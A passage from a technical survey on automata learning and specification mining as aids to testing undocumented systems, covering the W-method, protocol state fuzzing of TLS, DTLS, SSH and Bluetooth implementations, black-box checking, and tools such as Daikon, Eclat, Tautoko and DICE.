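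Checking these conditions takes time proportional to the square of the number of states in the tree. This is practical for a few thousand states, which is typical of protocol models when *k* is 2 or 3, but not for millions. Vaandrager and Melse leave open how often the faults in real systems fall within their fault domain for a small *k*. An evaluator who relies on this domain is still guessing about the system's internal structure, though the guess is less restrictive than before.

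### Inputs outside the alphabet

All these guarantees apply only to sequences of inputs from the learner's alphabet, which is the set of inputs that an analyst gave it. In an equivalence query, "all inputs" means all sequences over this alphabet.

Suppose the example server also accepts an undocumented message, r, which a technician can send to log in from any state. If the alphabet contains only c, l and d, the learner never sends r, so the model omits it. The server still passes every W-method test for every value of *k*, and random sequences of c, l and d can't reveal the omission either. The model is exactly right for its alphabet but leaves out the easiest way into the server. Black-box checking, which tests stated rules during learning, also misses behavior triggered only by messages outside the alphabet.

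Once the analyst suspects that r exists, finding its effect is easy. L* tries r from every known state while filling its table, and the results show that the server then accepts data. With four inputs, the W-method for *k* = 2 produces 510 tests instead of 240. Suspecting r is harder, because an analyst who compiles the alphabet from recorded traffic will miss r if the technician never used it during the recording.

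Fortz and colleagues assign this choice to the teacher, who provides the abstraction that makes a real system learnable. They also recall a 2011 survey that listed both equivalence queries and the choice of interface and abstraction as sources of incompleteness in black-box learning. A larger *k* reduces only the incompleteness that comes from equivalence queries.

A learner's inputs may also leave out waiting, in which case it cannot see what a server does after a long silence. *k-A-Complete Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines with Timers* (Pellen, 2025) extends the guarantee of Vaandrager and Melse to machines with timers and presents the first formal black-box testing method for them, though a tester must still decide that time might matter.

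### Testing as inference

Researchers noticed in the early 1980s that deciding whether observations determine a model is closely related to deciding whether a set of tests is thorough enough. In 1982 Timothy Budd and Dana Angluin considered two meanings of the claim that test data demonstrate a program's correctness, and related both to deciding whether two programs are equivalent. Bergadano and Gunetti (1996) explain that under the first meaning, testing uses examples of inputs and outputs as proof, or probabilistic evidence, that the program is equivalent to a specification that a computer can run.

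Elaine Weyuker proposed in 1983 that a tester could judge a set of tests by trying to infer the program's behavior from them. The tests contain enough information if the inferred model predicts the program's behavior accurately. For example, a learner that sees a leap-year function's results for only 2023, 2024 and 2025 might infer that every even year is a leap year. Running the function on 2026 would refute this and show that the three tests were inadequate.

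Fraser and Walkinshaw's *Assessing and generating test sets in terms of behavioural adequacy* (2015) contrasts this idea with measures based on a program's code, such as the share of its branches that the tests execute. Those measures can mislead even when the tests satisfy them fully. A tester who cannot see the code cannot compute them, but can still compare an inferred model's predictions with the system's outputs.

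Berg and colleagues show that, for finite state machines, the tests that can confirm a model are the same ones from which a learner could have derived it. They call a set of observations a conformance test suite for a machine if no other machine with the same number of states or fewer is consistent with all of them. They call a machine uniquely inferred from the observations if it is the only smallest machine consistent with them, and this condition holds exactly when the first one does.

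When an L* table is closed and consistent, its rows and columns form a set of W-method tests for *k* = 0. The 30 cells of the example table are therefore enough to prove that the three-state machine is right if the server has at most three states. After that, only tests for a larger *k* can add information.

Testing still takes less work than learning, because a tester starts with a model and can work out all the tests in advance. For a machine with *n* states, the number of tests for *k* = 0 grows at most in proportion to *n*² times the number of inputs. L* needs up to *n* times as many queries, even when a teacher answers its equivalence queries. Berg and colleagues attribute the difference to sequences that the learner must keep as possible new states because it can't tell which are redundant until it has finished.

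By this standard, tests can be adequate without revealing a fault. A learner that prefers simple rules would infer "every fourth year" from eight tests of the faulty leap-year function, one for each year from 2021 to 2028. That rule describes the function perfectly, yet all eight results are correct.

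## What has model learning found in real protocols and machines?

Most models learned from real systems are not guaranteed to be complete, but researchers have still used them to find serious security holes in widely used software. An incomplete model can be enough, because an attack needs only one bad path. Researchers also have to establish that the path is a fault, and they have done this in several ways.

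### TLS

A TLS connection begins with a handshake. The client and server exchange greetings, and the client sends a ClientKeyExchange message, which both sides use to compute secret keys. Each side then sends ChangeCipherSpec to announce that it will encrypt everything it sends from then on, and Finished, which contains a checksum of the handshake. They should exchange application data only after these steps.

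In *Protocol state fuzzing of TLS implementations* (2015), de Ruiter and Poll learned models of nine TLS implementations. Their basic alphabet for servers had eight messages, including HeartbeatRequest, which normally keeps an idle connection open. They used a version of L* and tested each hypothesis with the W-method, allowing for two extra states. They stopped extending a test once the server closed the connection. With a larger alphabet, this cut the number of test sequences for one server from 68,578 to 4,126.

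The table gives the results for some of the servers. JSSE is the TLS library that comes with Java.

| Server | States | Output queries | Test sequences | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GnuTLS 3.3.8 | 12 | 1,370 | 5,613 | 45 min |
| GnuTLS 3.3.12 | 7 | 456 | 1,347 | 9 min |
| JSSE 1.8.0_25 | 9 | 584 | 2,458 | 41 min |
| OpenSSL 1.0.1j | 11 | 680 | 2,348 | 16 min |
| RSA BSAFE for Java | 6 | 392 | 517 | 18 min |
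| RSA BSAFE for C | 9 | 584 | 26,353 | 8 h 16 min |

RSA BSAFE for C took so long because it leaves the connection open at the end of the protocol, which made the shortcut useless.

De Ruiter and Poll then read the diagrams, looking first for unexpected paths to a successful exchange of data, then for unnecessary states and odd responses. The JSSE model had two paths to application data, one of which skipped the client's ChangeCipherSpec message. On this path, the server encrypted its own data but accepted unencrypted data from the client. If an attacker had planted a client library that skipped the message, anyone on the network could have read and altered what the client sent, while both applications treated the connection as secure. Another research group found the same fault independently. Oracle released a fix in January 2015, and a model of the new version no longer contained the path.

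The fault in GnuTLS appeared as extra states in the learned model. A HeartbeatRequest during the handshake moved the server into a parallel chain of states, where the handshake continued but ended in an "internal error". The source code showed that the heartbeat erased the buffer of handshake messages the server needed to compute the final checksum. If both sides erased their buffers at the same moment, the handshake would succeed, but the checksum would no longer protect the earlier messages from tampering. The developers fixed this, and the model shrank from 12 states to 7.

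In OpenSSL 1.0.1j, a client could send another ChangeCipherSpec after a complete handshake, and the server then answered everything with "bad record MAC", an error that usually means the keys are wrong. This error led to a closer inspection, which showed that the server had started using the same keys in both directions.

The TLS standard describes the protocol in English and doesn't include a state machine, so De Ruiter and Poll had no official one to compare with. They relied on their knowledge of the protocol and on the principle that a security protocol should have no superfluous behavior. The principle works well for TLS, where an extra path to application data has no legitimate use. It would be a poor guide to an undocumented factory controller, whose extra states might be there for a good reason. Even in TLS, some superfluous behavior is harmless, such as the mbed TLS library's peculiar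 responses to some empty data messages. De Ruiter and Poll acknowledge that "in the end, we do have to decide which behaviour is unwanted."

They also list faults that their method would miss. The mapper sends well-formed messages, so the method doesn't find mistakes in how a server parses malformed ones, such as the Heartbleed bug in OpenSSL. It would also miss a backdoor that opens after a client sends the same message 100 times.

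### DTLS

DTLS adapts TLS to connections that may lose or reorder messages. An unexpected message may just have arrived early, so a DTLS server can't treat every one as an error, which makes its state machine more complicated. In *Analysis of DTLS Implementations Using Protocol State Fuzzing* (2020), Fiterău-Broştean, Jonsson and colleagues studied 13 server implementations with alphabets of 7 to 16 messages. The completed models had 10 to 66 states, with an average of 25, compared with nine for TLS. Learning each one took about 21,000 to 114,000 tests and from five hours to two and a half days.

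The most serious fault was again in JSSE. The researchers configured the server to require a certificate from every client. A client should send its certificate and then CertificateVerify, a signature that proves it holds the matching private key. In the learned model, a client could send its certificate late, leave out CertificateVerify and still complete the handshake. Certificates are usually public, so an attacker could log in as anyone whose certificate they had copied. The same fault affected ordinary TLS connections. Oracle fixed it in January 2020.

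The JSSE model was still incomplete after two days of learning, but it already contained the path. To find such paths, the researchers wrote a script that deletes every state from which a client can no longer complete the handshake. This reduced the 66-state model of PionDTLS, a library for video calls and similar uses, to 11 states that a person could read. They also compared the servers' responses with the published standard and read the source code behind anything unusual. The table shows how they recognized some of the other faults.

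| Server | Behavior | What showed it to be a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Scandium, PionDTLS | A client can complete the handshake without ChangeCipherSpec | A person found a path in the diagram that the standard does not allow |
| PionDTLS | After a handshake, the server accepts unencrypted data from anyone | The researchers noticed it while investigating the missing ChangeCipherSpec |
| PionDTLS | The server repeats its first reply until the client responds | The standard advises against this because attackers could use it to flood a third party |
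| GnuTLS, MbedTLS, NSS, OpenSSL | The server does not properly check that the client's second greeting matches its first | The standard requires the check |
| TinyDTLS (Eclipse version) | The server stops when ChangeCipherSpec is the first message | It crashed |

An evaluator could recognize the crash as a bug without knowing DTLS, but recognizing most of the other bugs took knowledge of what the standard required or what the messages were for. Fiterău-Broştean and colleagues also noticed that the implementations with the largest models had the most consequential bugs. After their report, Scandium's developers added a proper check on message order, and the library's largest model shrank from 45 states to 17. An evaluator without documentation could examine the components with the largest models first, though a model may be large simply because the system does more.

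### SSH and TCP

In *Model Learning and Model Checking of SSH Implementations*, Fiterău-Broştean, Lenaerts and colleagues (2017) found that the learned models of three servers for SSH, the remote-login protocol, were too complex to inspect by hand. They expressed requirements from the published standards in temporal logic and used a model checker, a program that searches every path through a model for a violation. One basic requirement is that rekeying, in which the client and server replace their secret keys during a session, should leave the session in the same state as before.

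The full alphabet had 21 messages, but the researchers left out the less interesting ones in some experiments to save queries. Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection*, later reused the models, which have 29 states for Dropbear, 31 for OpenSSH and 66 for Bitvise. All three servers met the security requirements, but each violated at least one functional requirement. Verleg (2016), in *Inferring SSH state machines using protocol state fuzzing*, had similarly found that the state machines of six servers were secure, but that OpenSSH had a bug that could close the connection after rekeying and two other servers did not properly support several channels at once.

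Vaandrager describes a similar study of TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic. A Windows 8 client sometimes ended a connection with a reset message when the standard called for an orderly close. The transition looks unremarkable in the diagram, and only the standard showed that it was wrong.

### Bluetooth devices and bank cards

Physical devices are harder to query than programs. Pferscher and Aichernig (2022), in *Fingerprinting and Analysis of Bluetooth Devices with Automata Learning*, studied six devices that use Bluetooth Low Energy, a version of Bluetooth for small battery-powered equipment. Their learner controlled a second Bluetooth device, which sent custom packets to the one under study. They learned how all six devices set up a connection and how three of them exchanged encryption keys. They learned these two stages separately because the key exchange often gave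 inconsistent results.

The Bluetooth device models in Pellen and colleagues' benchmark have only 3 to 16 states and 7 to 9 inputs. Much of the effort in learning such models went into waiting for responses and repeating queries until the results were consistent. Pferscher and Aichernig found behavior that contradicted the Bluetooth standard, and a sequence of messages that crashed one device. The devices also differed from one another in ways that weren't necessarily faults. For example, the standard doesn't fix the order in which devices request information about each other's features.

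The e.dentifier2 is a handheld card reader for customers of the Dutch bank ABN AMRO. *ABN AMRO e.dentifier2*, a page in an online collection of learned models, describes its small display, numeric keyboard, and OK and Cancel buttons. Customers are supposed to check a transaction on the display before approving it. An earlier manual analysis had found that an unusual sequence of commands over the USB cable could bypass the OK button. According to SIDN Labs' *Black box security analysis* (2019), this discovery raised the question of whether a learner could find such flaws automatically.

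Chalupar, Peherstorfer and colleagues (2014), in *Automated Reverse Engineering using Lego®*, used a Lego robot to press a card reader's keys and learned models of the old and updated versions. The old reader's model had four states and contained a known flaw, while the updated reader's model had three states and no longer contained it. This is weaker evidence than discovering an unknown flaw, because the researchers knew what to look for. But the models were small enough for anyone to read, and learning the new version was a direct way to check the repair.

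Researchers also learned models of Dutch, German, Swedish and British bank cards. Vaandrager reports that learning each card took between 855 and 1,696 queries and produced a model with four to eight states. Apart from the applications on the Dutch cards, all the models were different, even among cards that followed the same MasterCard standard. None of the models revealed a security problem.

### Comparing two learned models automatically

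A program can compare two learned Mealy machines by walking through them together from their starting states. It gives both machines each input in turn and compares the outputs. If the outputs match, it adds the resulting pair of states to a list to check, unless that pair is already there. If they differ, the inputs so far form a sequence that distinguishes the machines. If the program runs out of new pairs without finding a difference, the machines are equivalent. Two machines with *n* and *m* states have at most *nm* pairs, so the comparison is quick.

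Suppose that in a second version of the example server, a data message before login returns "err" and has no other effect. After c and d, both servers have returned "ok" and then "err", but the old one is in Logged in and the new one is in Connected. The input l then produces "err" from the old server and "ok" from the new one. The comparison program reports the sequence c, d, l after visiting four of the nine possible pairs of states.

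The sequence exposes the fault in the old server, but the program cannot determine which server is right. Differences between implementations are often harmless. In the TLS study, every implementation had a different model, but many of the differences were only in the error messages, which developers can choose freely. One library, nqsb-TLS, sent its own ChangeCipherSpec as soon as it received the client's, while all the others also waited for the client's Finished message. This was a deliberate design decision, which de Ruiter and Poll trace to an ambiguity in the standard. Someone who assumed the majority was right would have reported it as a bug. Comparing two implementations also misses any fault they share.

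Distinguishing sequences can identify the software a remote server runs, without anyone having to judge which behavior is correct. Security researchers call this fingerprinting. Janssen (2021), in *Fingerprinting TLS Implementations Using Model Learning*, learned models of more than 200 versions of two major TLS implementations for this purpose. An auditor who identifies the version can then look up its known faults.

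### Black-box checking

In the SSH study of 2017, the researchers applied their requirements only to the finished models. In 1999 Doron Peled, Moshe Vardi and Mihalis Yannakakis had proposed using the requirements much earlier, in a method that they called black-box checking. It works as follows:

1. The learner builds a hypothesis from its output queries.
2. A model checker searches the hypothesis for a path that violates a stated requirement.
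3. If it finds one, the learner sends the same inputs to the real system. If the outputs match the prediction, the violation is real. If they don't, the hypothesis is wrong, and the learner uses the sequence as a counterexample to improve it.
4. If the model checker finds no violation, conformance tests look for a difference between the hypothesis and the system. Any difference goes back to the learner. If the tests find none, the process stops.

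The requirement for the example server might be that it never accepts data before a successful login. A two-state machine can express this. It starts in "no login", where d must not produce "ok", and moves to "login done" when l produces "ok". The model checker explores this machine and the hypothesis together, much as in a comparison of two models. If *L*(*H*) is the set of input and output sequences that the hypothesis can produce, and *L*(*S*) is the set that the requirement allows, then the hypothesis meets the requirement if every sequence in *L*(*H*) is also in *L*(*S*).

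For the three-state model of the example server, the checker finds the path c, d, d, with the outputs ok, err, ok. The real server returns the same outputs, which confirms the violation. Suppose instead that the server is correct, but an early hypothesis wrongly has a transition from Connected to Logged in on d. The checker would find the same path, but the real server would refuse the last message. The learner would then use the path as a counterexample to correct its hypothesis. Replaying the path prevents false alarms caused by errors in the model, but not those caused by a badly chosen requirement.

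### The evaluation on 77 models

Pellen and colleagues published the first systematic evaluation of how quickly black-box checking finds bugs. They took 77 models that other researchers had learned from Bluetooth devices, SSH servers, DTLS clients and servers, and industrial controllers, and simulated each system from its model. The requirements they checked came from the earlier studies, many of which had taken them from published standards. They used L# as the learner and repeated each experiment 50 times.

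When the learner could obtain the full model, black-box checking found violations with an average of 3.4 percent of the queries needed to learn that model first. It used 27.2 percent as many output queries but only 1.9 percent as many test queries, so the saving came mostly from skipping the tests that a learner needs to complete a model. The saving applies only to requirements that the system violates, because checking stops early only when it finds a violation.

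The hardest models came from the industrial track of RERS 2019, a competition for verification tools, and describe controller software from ASML. Black-box checking found 94 percent of the violations in this set, often without learning the full model. One controller has 3,966 states and violates five of its 17 requirements. Hypotheses averaging 29 states were enough to find all five violations. But for another controller, the method found only three of eight.

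The researchers also compared black-box checking with model-based testing, which derived its tests directly from the requirements without learning anything about the system. The comparison covered 27 violations in some of the simpler systems. Black-box checking found all 27 in each of 50 runs. Model-based testing found 19 in at least one run, but only seven in every run. The learned hypothesis seems to help because it leads the tester to states that random exploration rarely reaches.

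These results are somewhat optimistic because the systems were simulated. A simulated system responds instantly and consistently, unlike the Bluetooth devices. It also contains only behavior that an earlier learner found, so any violations that learner missed aren't counted. In most of the experiments, the researchers could stop testing as soon as the hypothesis matched the simulated system, which is impossible with a real black box. They could calculate the 94 percent only because they had the full models and knew the total number of violations.

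The method also finds only violations of the requirements it is given. Checking a rule about logging in would not have revealed the heartbeat fault in GnuTLS, which de Ruiter and Poll found by asking why the model had so many states.

Marksteiner, Sjödin and Sirjani (2025), in *From Automata Learning to Model Checking*, try to reduce the work of writing requirements for each protocol. They state general security properties once, such as that access requires authentication. For each new protocol, an engineer fills in a small table of which inputs and outputs count as gaining or losing authentication. For the example server, the table would list the input l with the output "ok" as gaining authentication, and the input d with the output "ok" as access. A program adds the table to the learned model, and a model checker can then find the sequence c, d, d. They applied the method to NFC, the short-range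 radio standard behind contactless cards, and to UDS, a diagnostic protocol for cars.

An engineer who knows the protocol can fill in the table easily. For an undocumented system, someone must first work out which message is the login. That takes less knowledge than writing a full specification, and a message name like "login" or a few experiments may be enough. A mistake in the table would make the checker test for the wrong thing.

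### Replacing old controllers

Companies that replace old software often have a simpler standard of correctness, because the new component has to behave like the old one. Vaandrager describes a case at Philips, where new hardware for starting up and shutting down a medical X-ray system needed a new version of its control software. Some machines would keep the old hardware and software, so both versions had to have exactly the same external behavior.

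The engineers learned a model of each version and compared the two models automatically. Whenever the comparison found an input sequence that distinguished the models, they ran it on both real components. If a component did not behave as its model predicted, the learner improved that model. If both components behaved as predicted, the components differed. The engineers then decided which response was unsatisfactory and changed the old software, the new software or both. They began with a small set of inputs and enlarged it step by step.

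Comparing the two versions revealed faults in both before the new component was integrated, which avoided expensive corrections later. This use of model learning suits an evaluator without documentation particularly well because nobody has to write requirements, and every difference comes with a short sequence of inputs that an engineer can try. People also have fewer decisions to make, since they judge only the behavior that differs between the versions.

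But the comparison treats the old component's behavior as correct, including its faults. If the new version of the example server copied the path that skips the login, the comparison would show no difference, and nobody would have a reason to examine that path. If a programmer had removed the fault, the repair would show up as a difference, and an engineer in a hurry might put the fault back. The faults in Philips's old software were found because the new software behaved differently. Keeping a fault can also be the right decision if other equipment depends on it.

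Confirming that a replacement is equivalent also takes more learning than finding a violation, because a small hypothesis can reveal a violation but cannot show that a new controller behaves the same way in every state. Full models of the ASML controllers can be hard to learn, since some of the controllers have more than 150 inputs. In what Pellen and colleagues believe to be the best earlier result on this set, researchers tried 23 of the 30 controllers, leaving out the seven largest, and learned full models of 15.

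## Can a recovered specification point testers to inputs worth trying?

The engineers at Philips had two versions of a controller, and each difference between them came with an input worth trying. An evaluator with only one system and a few passing tests can instead infer a specification from those tests, which shows the limits of what they covered. If a new input doesn't fit the specification, the system has done something it never did in the earlier runs. Several tools use these mismatches to choose tests.

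### Keeping the tests that change the description

Harder and colleagues' operational difference technique builds a test suite from candidates supplied by an outside source, which may be a person, a random generator or a record of actual use. The suite starts empty. For each candidate, Daikon infers properties from the suite with and without it, and the candidate is added only if the properties differ. The process stops when *n* candidates in a row leave the properties unchanged. The table shows the process for the absolute-value procedure, with *n* = 3.

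| Candidate | Effect on the inferred properties | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | *x* is always 5, and the result is *x* | Yes |
| 1 | The precondition loosens to *x* ≥ 1 | Yes |
| 4 | None | No |
| −1 | The precondition loosens to *x* ≥ −1, and for −1 the result is −*x* | Yes |
| −6 | The precondition disappears, and the rule for −1 extends to all lower numbers | Yes |
| −3 | None | No |
| 0 | Both rules extend to 0, and the lowest possible result falls from 1 to 0 | Yes |
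| 7, −8, 3 | None | No |

The final suite is 5, 1, −1, −6, 0. A tester might well choose a similar mix of positive numbers, negative numbers and zero by hand, but the technique needed no information about the procedure's purpose.

Now suppose the procedure wrongly returns 7 for −7,000. If −7,000 were tried as a candidate, it would join the suite because it would break the rule for negative numbers. But here the process stops after 7, −8 and 3, without trying −7,000. If the source can produce −7,000, a larger *n* would give the fault more chances to appear, but the process would take longer.

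Harder and colleagues tried the technique on eight C programs with 163 known faults. Seven had 136 to 456 lines of code, and the eighth, `space`, had 6,201. They drew candidates from pools of 1,052 to 13,585 existing tests and set *n* to 50. On average, the resulting suites found 50.2 percent of the faults with 19.3 tests, while suites built to execute every branch of the code found 48.6 percent with 28.9.

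The saving in tests comes entirely from `space`, where the technique's suites averaged 62.5 tests, compared with 155.2 for branch coverage. The technique's suites also found fewer of the faults in `space`, 79.5 percent compared with 90.9 percent. On the seven small programs, the technique found slightly more faults than branch coverage but also used slightly more tests.

Because larger test suites tend to find more faults, the researchers also compared the methods at equal sizes. They combined or trimmed each method's suites to several common sizes, plotted the faults found against size, and compared the areas under the curves. Random selection scores 1.00 on this measure. Operational difference scored 1.64, just below branch coverage at 1.66 and above statement coverage at 1.53. Def-use coverage, which tests the connections between places where a program sets a variable and places where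 it uses the value, scored highest at 1.73.

Operational difference and branch coverage were good at finding different faults. Of the 163 faults, operational difference was significantly better for 65 and branch coverage for 33. The gap came from faults that change a computed value but not the program's branching, such as a wrong operator. The inferred properties were a useful guide even after tests had covered every branch. When the researchers started with suites that had full branch coverage and added tests that changed these properties, the score rose from 1.70 to 2.16.

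Test suites that yielded more accurate properties also tended to find more faults. To measure accuracy, Harder and colleagues inferred a reference set of properties from each program's full pool of tests. They then averaged the share of a suite's properties that were in the reference set and the share of reference properties that the suite recovered. If a suite yields 12 properties, nine of them among the ten in the reference set, its score is (9/12 + 9/10)/2 = 0.825. Among suites that already executed every statement, the relationship was statistically significant in five of seven programs, where a one-point rise in this score went with a rise of about half a point in the share of faults found.

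These experiments had two advantages that an evaluator of an undocumented system would lack. People had carefully built the candidate pools so that at least 30 tests covered each reachable branch. The researchers also had a correct version of every program, and they counted a fault as found when the faulty version's output differed from the correct version's. The 50.2 percent is therefore the share of faults that the tests exposed, including any that no one could have recognized without the correct version.

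### Reporting the tests that break the description

In *Tool-Assisted Unit Test Selection Based on Operational Violations*, Xie and Notkin used inferred properties to generate tests as well as select them. Their tool writes the properties Daikon infers into a Java class as contracts, then passes the class to Jtest, a commercial test generator, which searches for inputs that violate the contracts. A developer then inspects one test for each violated property.

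The inferred preconditions kept Jtest from trying some useful inputs. For example, the existing tests for a stack of whole numbers had never used a negative number, so Daikon inferred that the stack never contained one, and Jtest didn't try any. When Xie and Notkin removed the preconditions, Jtest put −1 on the stack and called `top`, which returns the top item. It returned −1, but `top` also returns −1 when the stack is empty, so a caller cannot tell whether the stack is empty or has −1 on top. The test violated the inferred rule that `top` returns −1 exactly when the stack is empty. Xie and Notkin note that even a suite that covers every path through the code might miss this fault. They also say that it is a fault only if the stack is meant to hold negative numbers, which cannot be determined from the test.

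They ran the tool on 12 combinations of a small class and a test suite. In the first round, the median share of selected tests that revealed a fault was 20 percent with the preconditions and 68 percent without them. Without preconditions, the tool selected 99 tests in total, of which 44 revealed faults. Selecting tests that reached new branches produced only 11 tests, one of which revealed a fault.

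The 68 percent is probably too generous. Citing a personal communication from Xie, Pacheco and Ernst report in *Eclat* that most of the errors came from illegal inputs, which the class was never required to handle. Without preconditions, the tool did not help developers recognize such inputs.

Eclat, Pacheco and Ernst's own tool, keeps the preconditions and uses them to sort the results. It takes a Java class and a set of correct runs, infers a model with Daikon, generates new inputs and records which properties each input violates. Eclat assigns each property high or low confidence. For example, a property that holds at every point in the class gets more confidence than one that holds only when a single procedure starts, because more samples support it. Eclat treats violations of high-confidence properties and some kinds of exception as severe. It then uses this table to label each input.

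| Severe violation when the procedure starts? | Severe violation when it returns? | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Illegal input |
| Yes or no | No | Normal operation |
| No | Yes | Likely to reveal a fault |

The top row is based on the idea that a procedure may do anything if its caller breaks a precondition. Eclat discards inputs with the first two labels. It groups the others by the properties they break and reports one input from each group, so that the tester doesn't see the same fault many times.

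Pacheco and Ernst's main example is a stack that holds at most two numbers, a version of the class Xie and Notkin use. One student wrote the code and another wrote eight tests, all of which passed. Eclat inferred a model from these tests, generated 475 inputs and reported four of them.

| Reported input | What happened | Result of inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Ask an empty stack whether it contains 2 | It broke the rule that the number asked about is always in the stack's array | False alarm: the tests had never asked about a missing number |
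| Compare a stack with null | The program threw an exception | Fault |
| Remove an item from an empty stack | The count of items fell below zero | Fault |
| Add 3, then add 1 | It broke a rule relating the last item to the array's length | False alarm: the rule had held by coincidence |

The first report depended on the confidence levels. The input also broke a matching rule about the start of the procedure, but that rule had low confidence, so Eclat counted only the violation at the end. With high confidence in both rules, Eclat would have discarded the input as illegal, and the tester would not have learned about the gap in the tests.

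The eight tests had missed both faults, and every earlier study of this class had also missed the fault involving null. Only 12 of the 475 inputs revealed either fault, so a tester who picked four inputs at random would have had about a 90 percent chance of finding neither.

The full evaluation covered 567 implementations of 46 Java interfaces, most of them students' solutions to programming assignments. Some programs had formal specifications, which the researchers used only to check the results. For these programs, 22 percent of the reported inputs revealed a fault, compared with 2 percent of the other inputs. Across all the programs, an average run generated 1,719 inputs and reported about seven, one of which revealed a fault. A tester could inspect that many by hand, but most were false alarms. The labels also missed nearly two-thirds of the inputs that would have revealed a fault.

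Pacheco and Ernst also tested whether new behavior alone suggests a fault. They separated the inputs labeled normal into those that broke no property and those that broke only low-confidence properties. The second group was no more likely to reveal faults than the first. An input that falls outside the model may be worth adding to the tests, but in this experiment it was a sign of a fault only if it broke a well-supported property.

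### A simpler signal

An uncaught exception is a warning sign that needs no model. In *An Empirical Comparison of Automated Generation and Classification Techniques*, d'Amorim, Pacheco and colleagues compared this sign with inferred models on 61 of the programs from the Eclat study. They generated inputs both at random and by symbolic execution, which works out what inputs would take the program down each path. For each pairing of input generator with exceptions or models, the table counts the tests reported and the distinct violations of the programs' formal specifications among them.

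| Inputs | Signal | Tests reported | Distinct violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Inferred model | 93 | 8 |
| Random | Exceptions alone | 151 | 13 |
| Symbolic | Inferred model | 98 | 7 |
| Symbolic | Exceptions alone | 335 | 11 |

Looking only for exceptions revealed more faults than using a model, even though the tools that used a model also looked for exceptions. Those tools missed faults because some of the models' preconditions were too strict. On the bounded stack, exceptions alone revealed both faults without a false alarm. The model inferred from the student's eight tests also revealed both, but with one false alarm. A model inferred from a larger suite for the same class included the precondition that a stack is never compared with null, so the tool discarded as illegal the input that would have revealed a fault.

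The models still revealed some faults that exceptions did not, and d'Amorim and colleagues recommend using both signals. For an evaluator without documentation, the greater danger is trusting inferred preconditions. These preconditions describe how earlier callers happened to use a procedure, so an input that violates one may be an input nobody has tried.

### Filling the gaps in a state machine

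A mined state machine also shows what the tests have left out. If it has five states and the class has 20 procedures, there are 100 combinations of state and procedure, and any combination without a transition is a possible test. *Generating Test Cases for Specification Mining* (Dallmeier, Knopp and colleagues, 2010) describes Tautoko, a tool that generates these tests. It adds a call to an existing test, or removes earlier calls so that a later one happens in a different state. It then runs the changed tests and merges the results into the model. *Automatically Generating Test Cases for Specification Mining* (Dallmeier, Knopp and colleagues, 2011) describes an extended version that can also start without any existing tests.

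Unlike L*, Tautoko identifies states by reading the values stored inside the object, so it needs more access than a black-box tester has.

One of the classes Dallmeier and colleagues studied sends email. Its own tests produced a model with five states and 11 transitions, none of which raised an exception. After the researchers ran 55 changed versions of those tests, the model had 33 transitions, nine of which raised exceptions. For example, calling `quit` before opening a connection causes an error. Across all six classes, the number of transitions grew from 110 to 447, and the number that raised exceptions grew from 15 to 103. The researchers suggest that developers seldom test for exceptions, partly because such a test often covers only a few extra lines of code.

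To test whether the larger, enriched models were more useful, the researchers took applications that use these classes and randomly added or removed calls. A checker then compared each changed application with the model, without running the application. It flagged 27 of the 120 changes that caused an exception when it used the original models, and 110 when it used the enriched ones. False alarms fell only from 421 to 352, out of 604 harmless changes. The researchers attribute some of these false alarms to shortcuts in the checker.

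Tautoko treats a call as illegal if it raises an exception. This works for classes that check how other code uses them. The bounded stack doesn't check whether it is empty before removing an item. It lowers the count to −1 without raising an exception, so Tautoko would add an ordinary transition to the model.

Kang and Lo (2021), in *Adversarial Specification Mining*, choose tests by trying to refute the mined rules. Their tool, DICE, mines rules about order, such as "*b* never follows *a*", and then searches for a test that breaks each one. The search keeps the tests that come closest to breaking a rule, changes them slightly and tries again. For three Java classes, other researchers had published human judgments of every possible rule of the kinds DICE uses. Given all these rules, DICE refuted 93 percent of those judged incorrect. EvoSuite, an ordinary test generator, failed to refute more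 than four times as many incorrect rules as DICE did.

When DICE finds behavior that breaks a rule, it treats the rule as wrong and adds the behavior to its model, whereas Eclat would report the same behavior as a possible fault. Kang and Lo's choice makes sense for mature library classes, where an unusual sequence of calls is probably legal. If the class had a fault, though, DICE might find the faulty behavior and add it to the model as correct usage.

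Kang and Lo also gave their models to a fuzzer, a program that sends a server many varied messages to try to make it fail. A fuzzer without a model may take a long time to find the sequence of messages that reaches code deep in the server. With DICE's models, the fuzzer covered more of the code of an FTP server, which transfers files. Covering more code gives a fuzzer more chances to find faults, but doesn't guarantee that it will find any.

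### Breaking the rules on purpose

Most violations of mined rules in the study by Legunsen and colleagues were harmless, so an evaluator with a long list of mined rules needs to know which ones matter. In *Testing Mined Specifications*, Gabel and Su checked this by changing the program instead of its inputs. For a mined rule that call *a* must come before call *b*, their tool delays *a* until *b* has finished and then runs the program's tests. If the tests still pass, the rule was apparently unnecessary.

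One of their example rules is that a program marks a file as archived before it records whether the file is a symbolic link. Reversing the two calls made no difference. Another rule concerns a library that generates Java bytecode, the instructions a Java virtual machine runs. Reversing two calls caused no immediate crash, but the library produced invalid bytecode, and a test failed much later.

Gabel and Su ran the tool on 7,848 rules mined from ten widely used Java programs, which took two weeks of computing time.

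| Result of trying to break the rule | Rules |
|---|---|
| The tool could not break it | 963 |
| The program crashed before the calls could be reversed | 1,845 |
| The tool broke it, and the tests still passed | 4,303 |
| The program crashed during one of the two reversed calls | 261 |
| Both calls finished, but the tests failed afterward | 476 |

The tool classified only the last two groups, 737 rules in all, as likely requirements. It broke 4,303 rules, 55 percent of the total, without consequences. Gabel and Su inspected a random sample of 25 of these and agreed that the order didn't matter in any of them. They are less sure of the 1,845 rules in the second row, because the experiment never really took place for those.

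The 476 rules in the last row are the most interesting for a tester, because breaking one corrupts the program without an immediate crash. In the search library Lucene, for example, saving changes to an index after closing it damages the index without an error message. If other software can make these calls in the wrong order, a tester has a specific sequence to try.

These programs were much larger than the classes in the earlier studies, and the method removed many coincidental rules that a person would otherwise have had to check. But it must modify the program, so it does not work on a remote service. It also needs tests that can detect when a modification breaks the program. If a program has none, Gabel and Su's tool runs the unmodified program on random inputs and treats its outputs as correct. A rule then counts as necessary if breaking it changes those outputs, even if the change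 corrects a fault.

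## Can a recovered specification say that a behavior is wrong?

Treating a program's present outputs as correct, as Gabel and Su's tool sometimes does, invites the main objection to using a recovered specification as a test oracle. The objection has four steps:

1. An inference tool selects rules or models because they are true of the runs it observed.
2. No observed run can therefore violate them.
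3. If a fault occurred in those runs, the recovered specification permits the fault.
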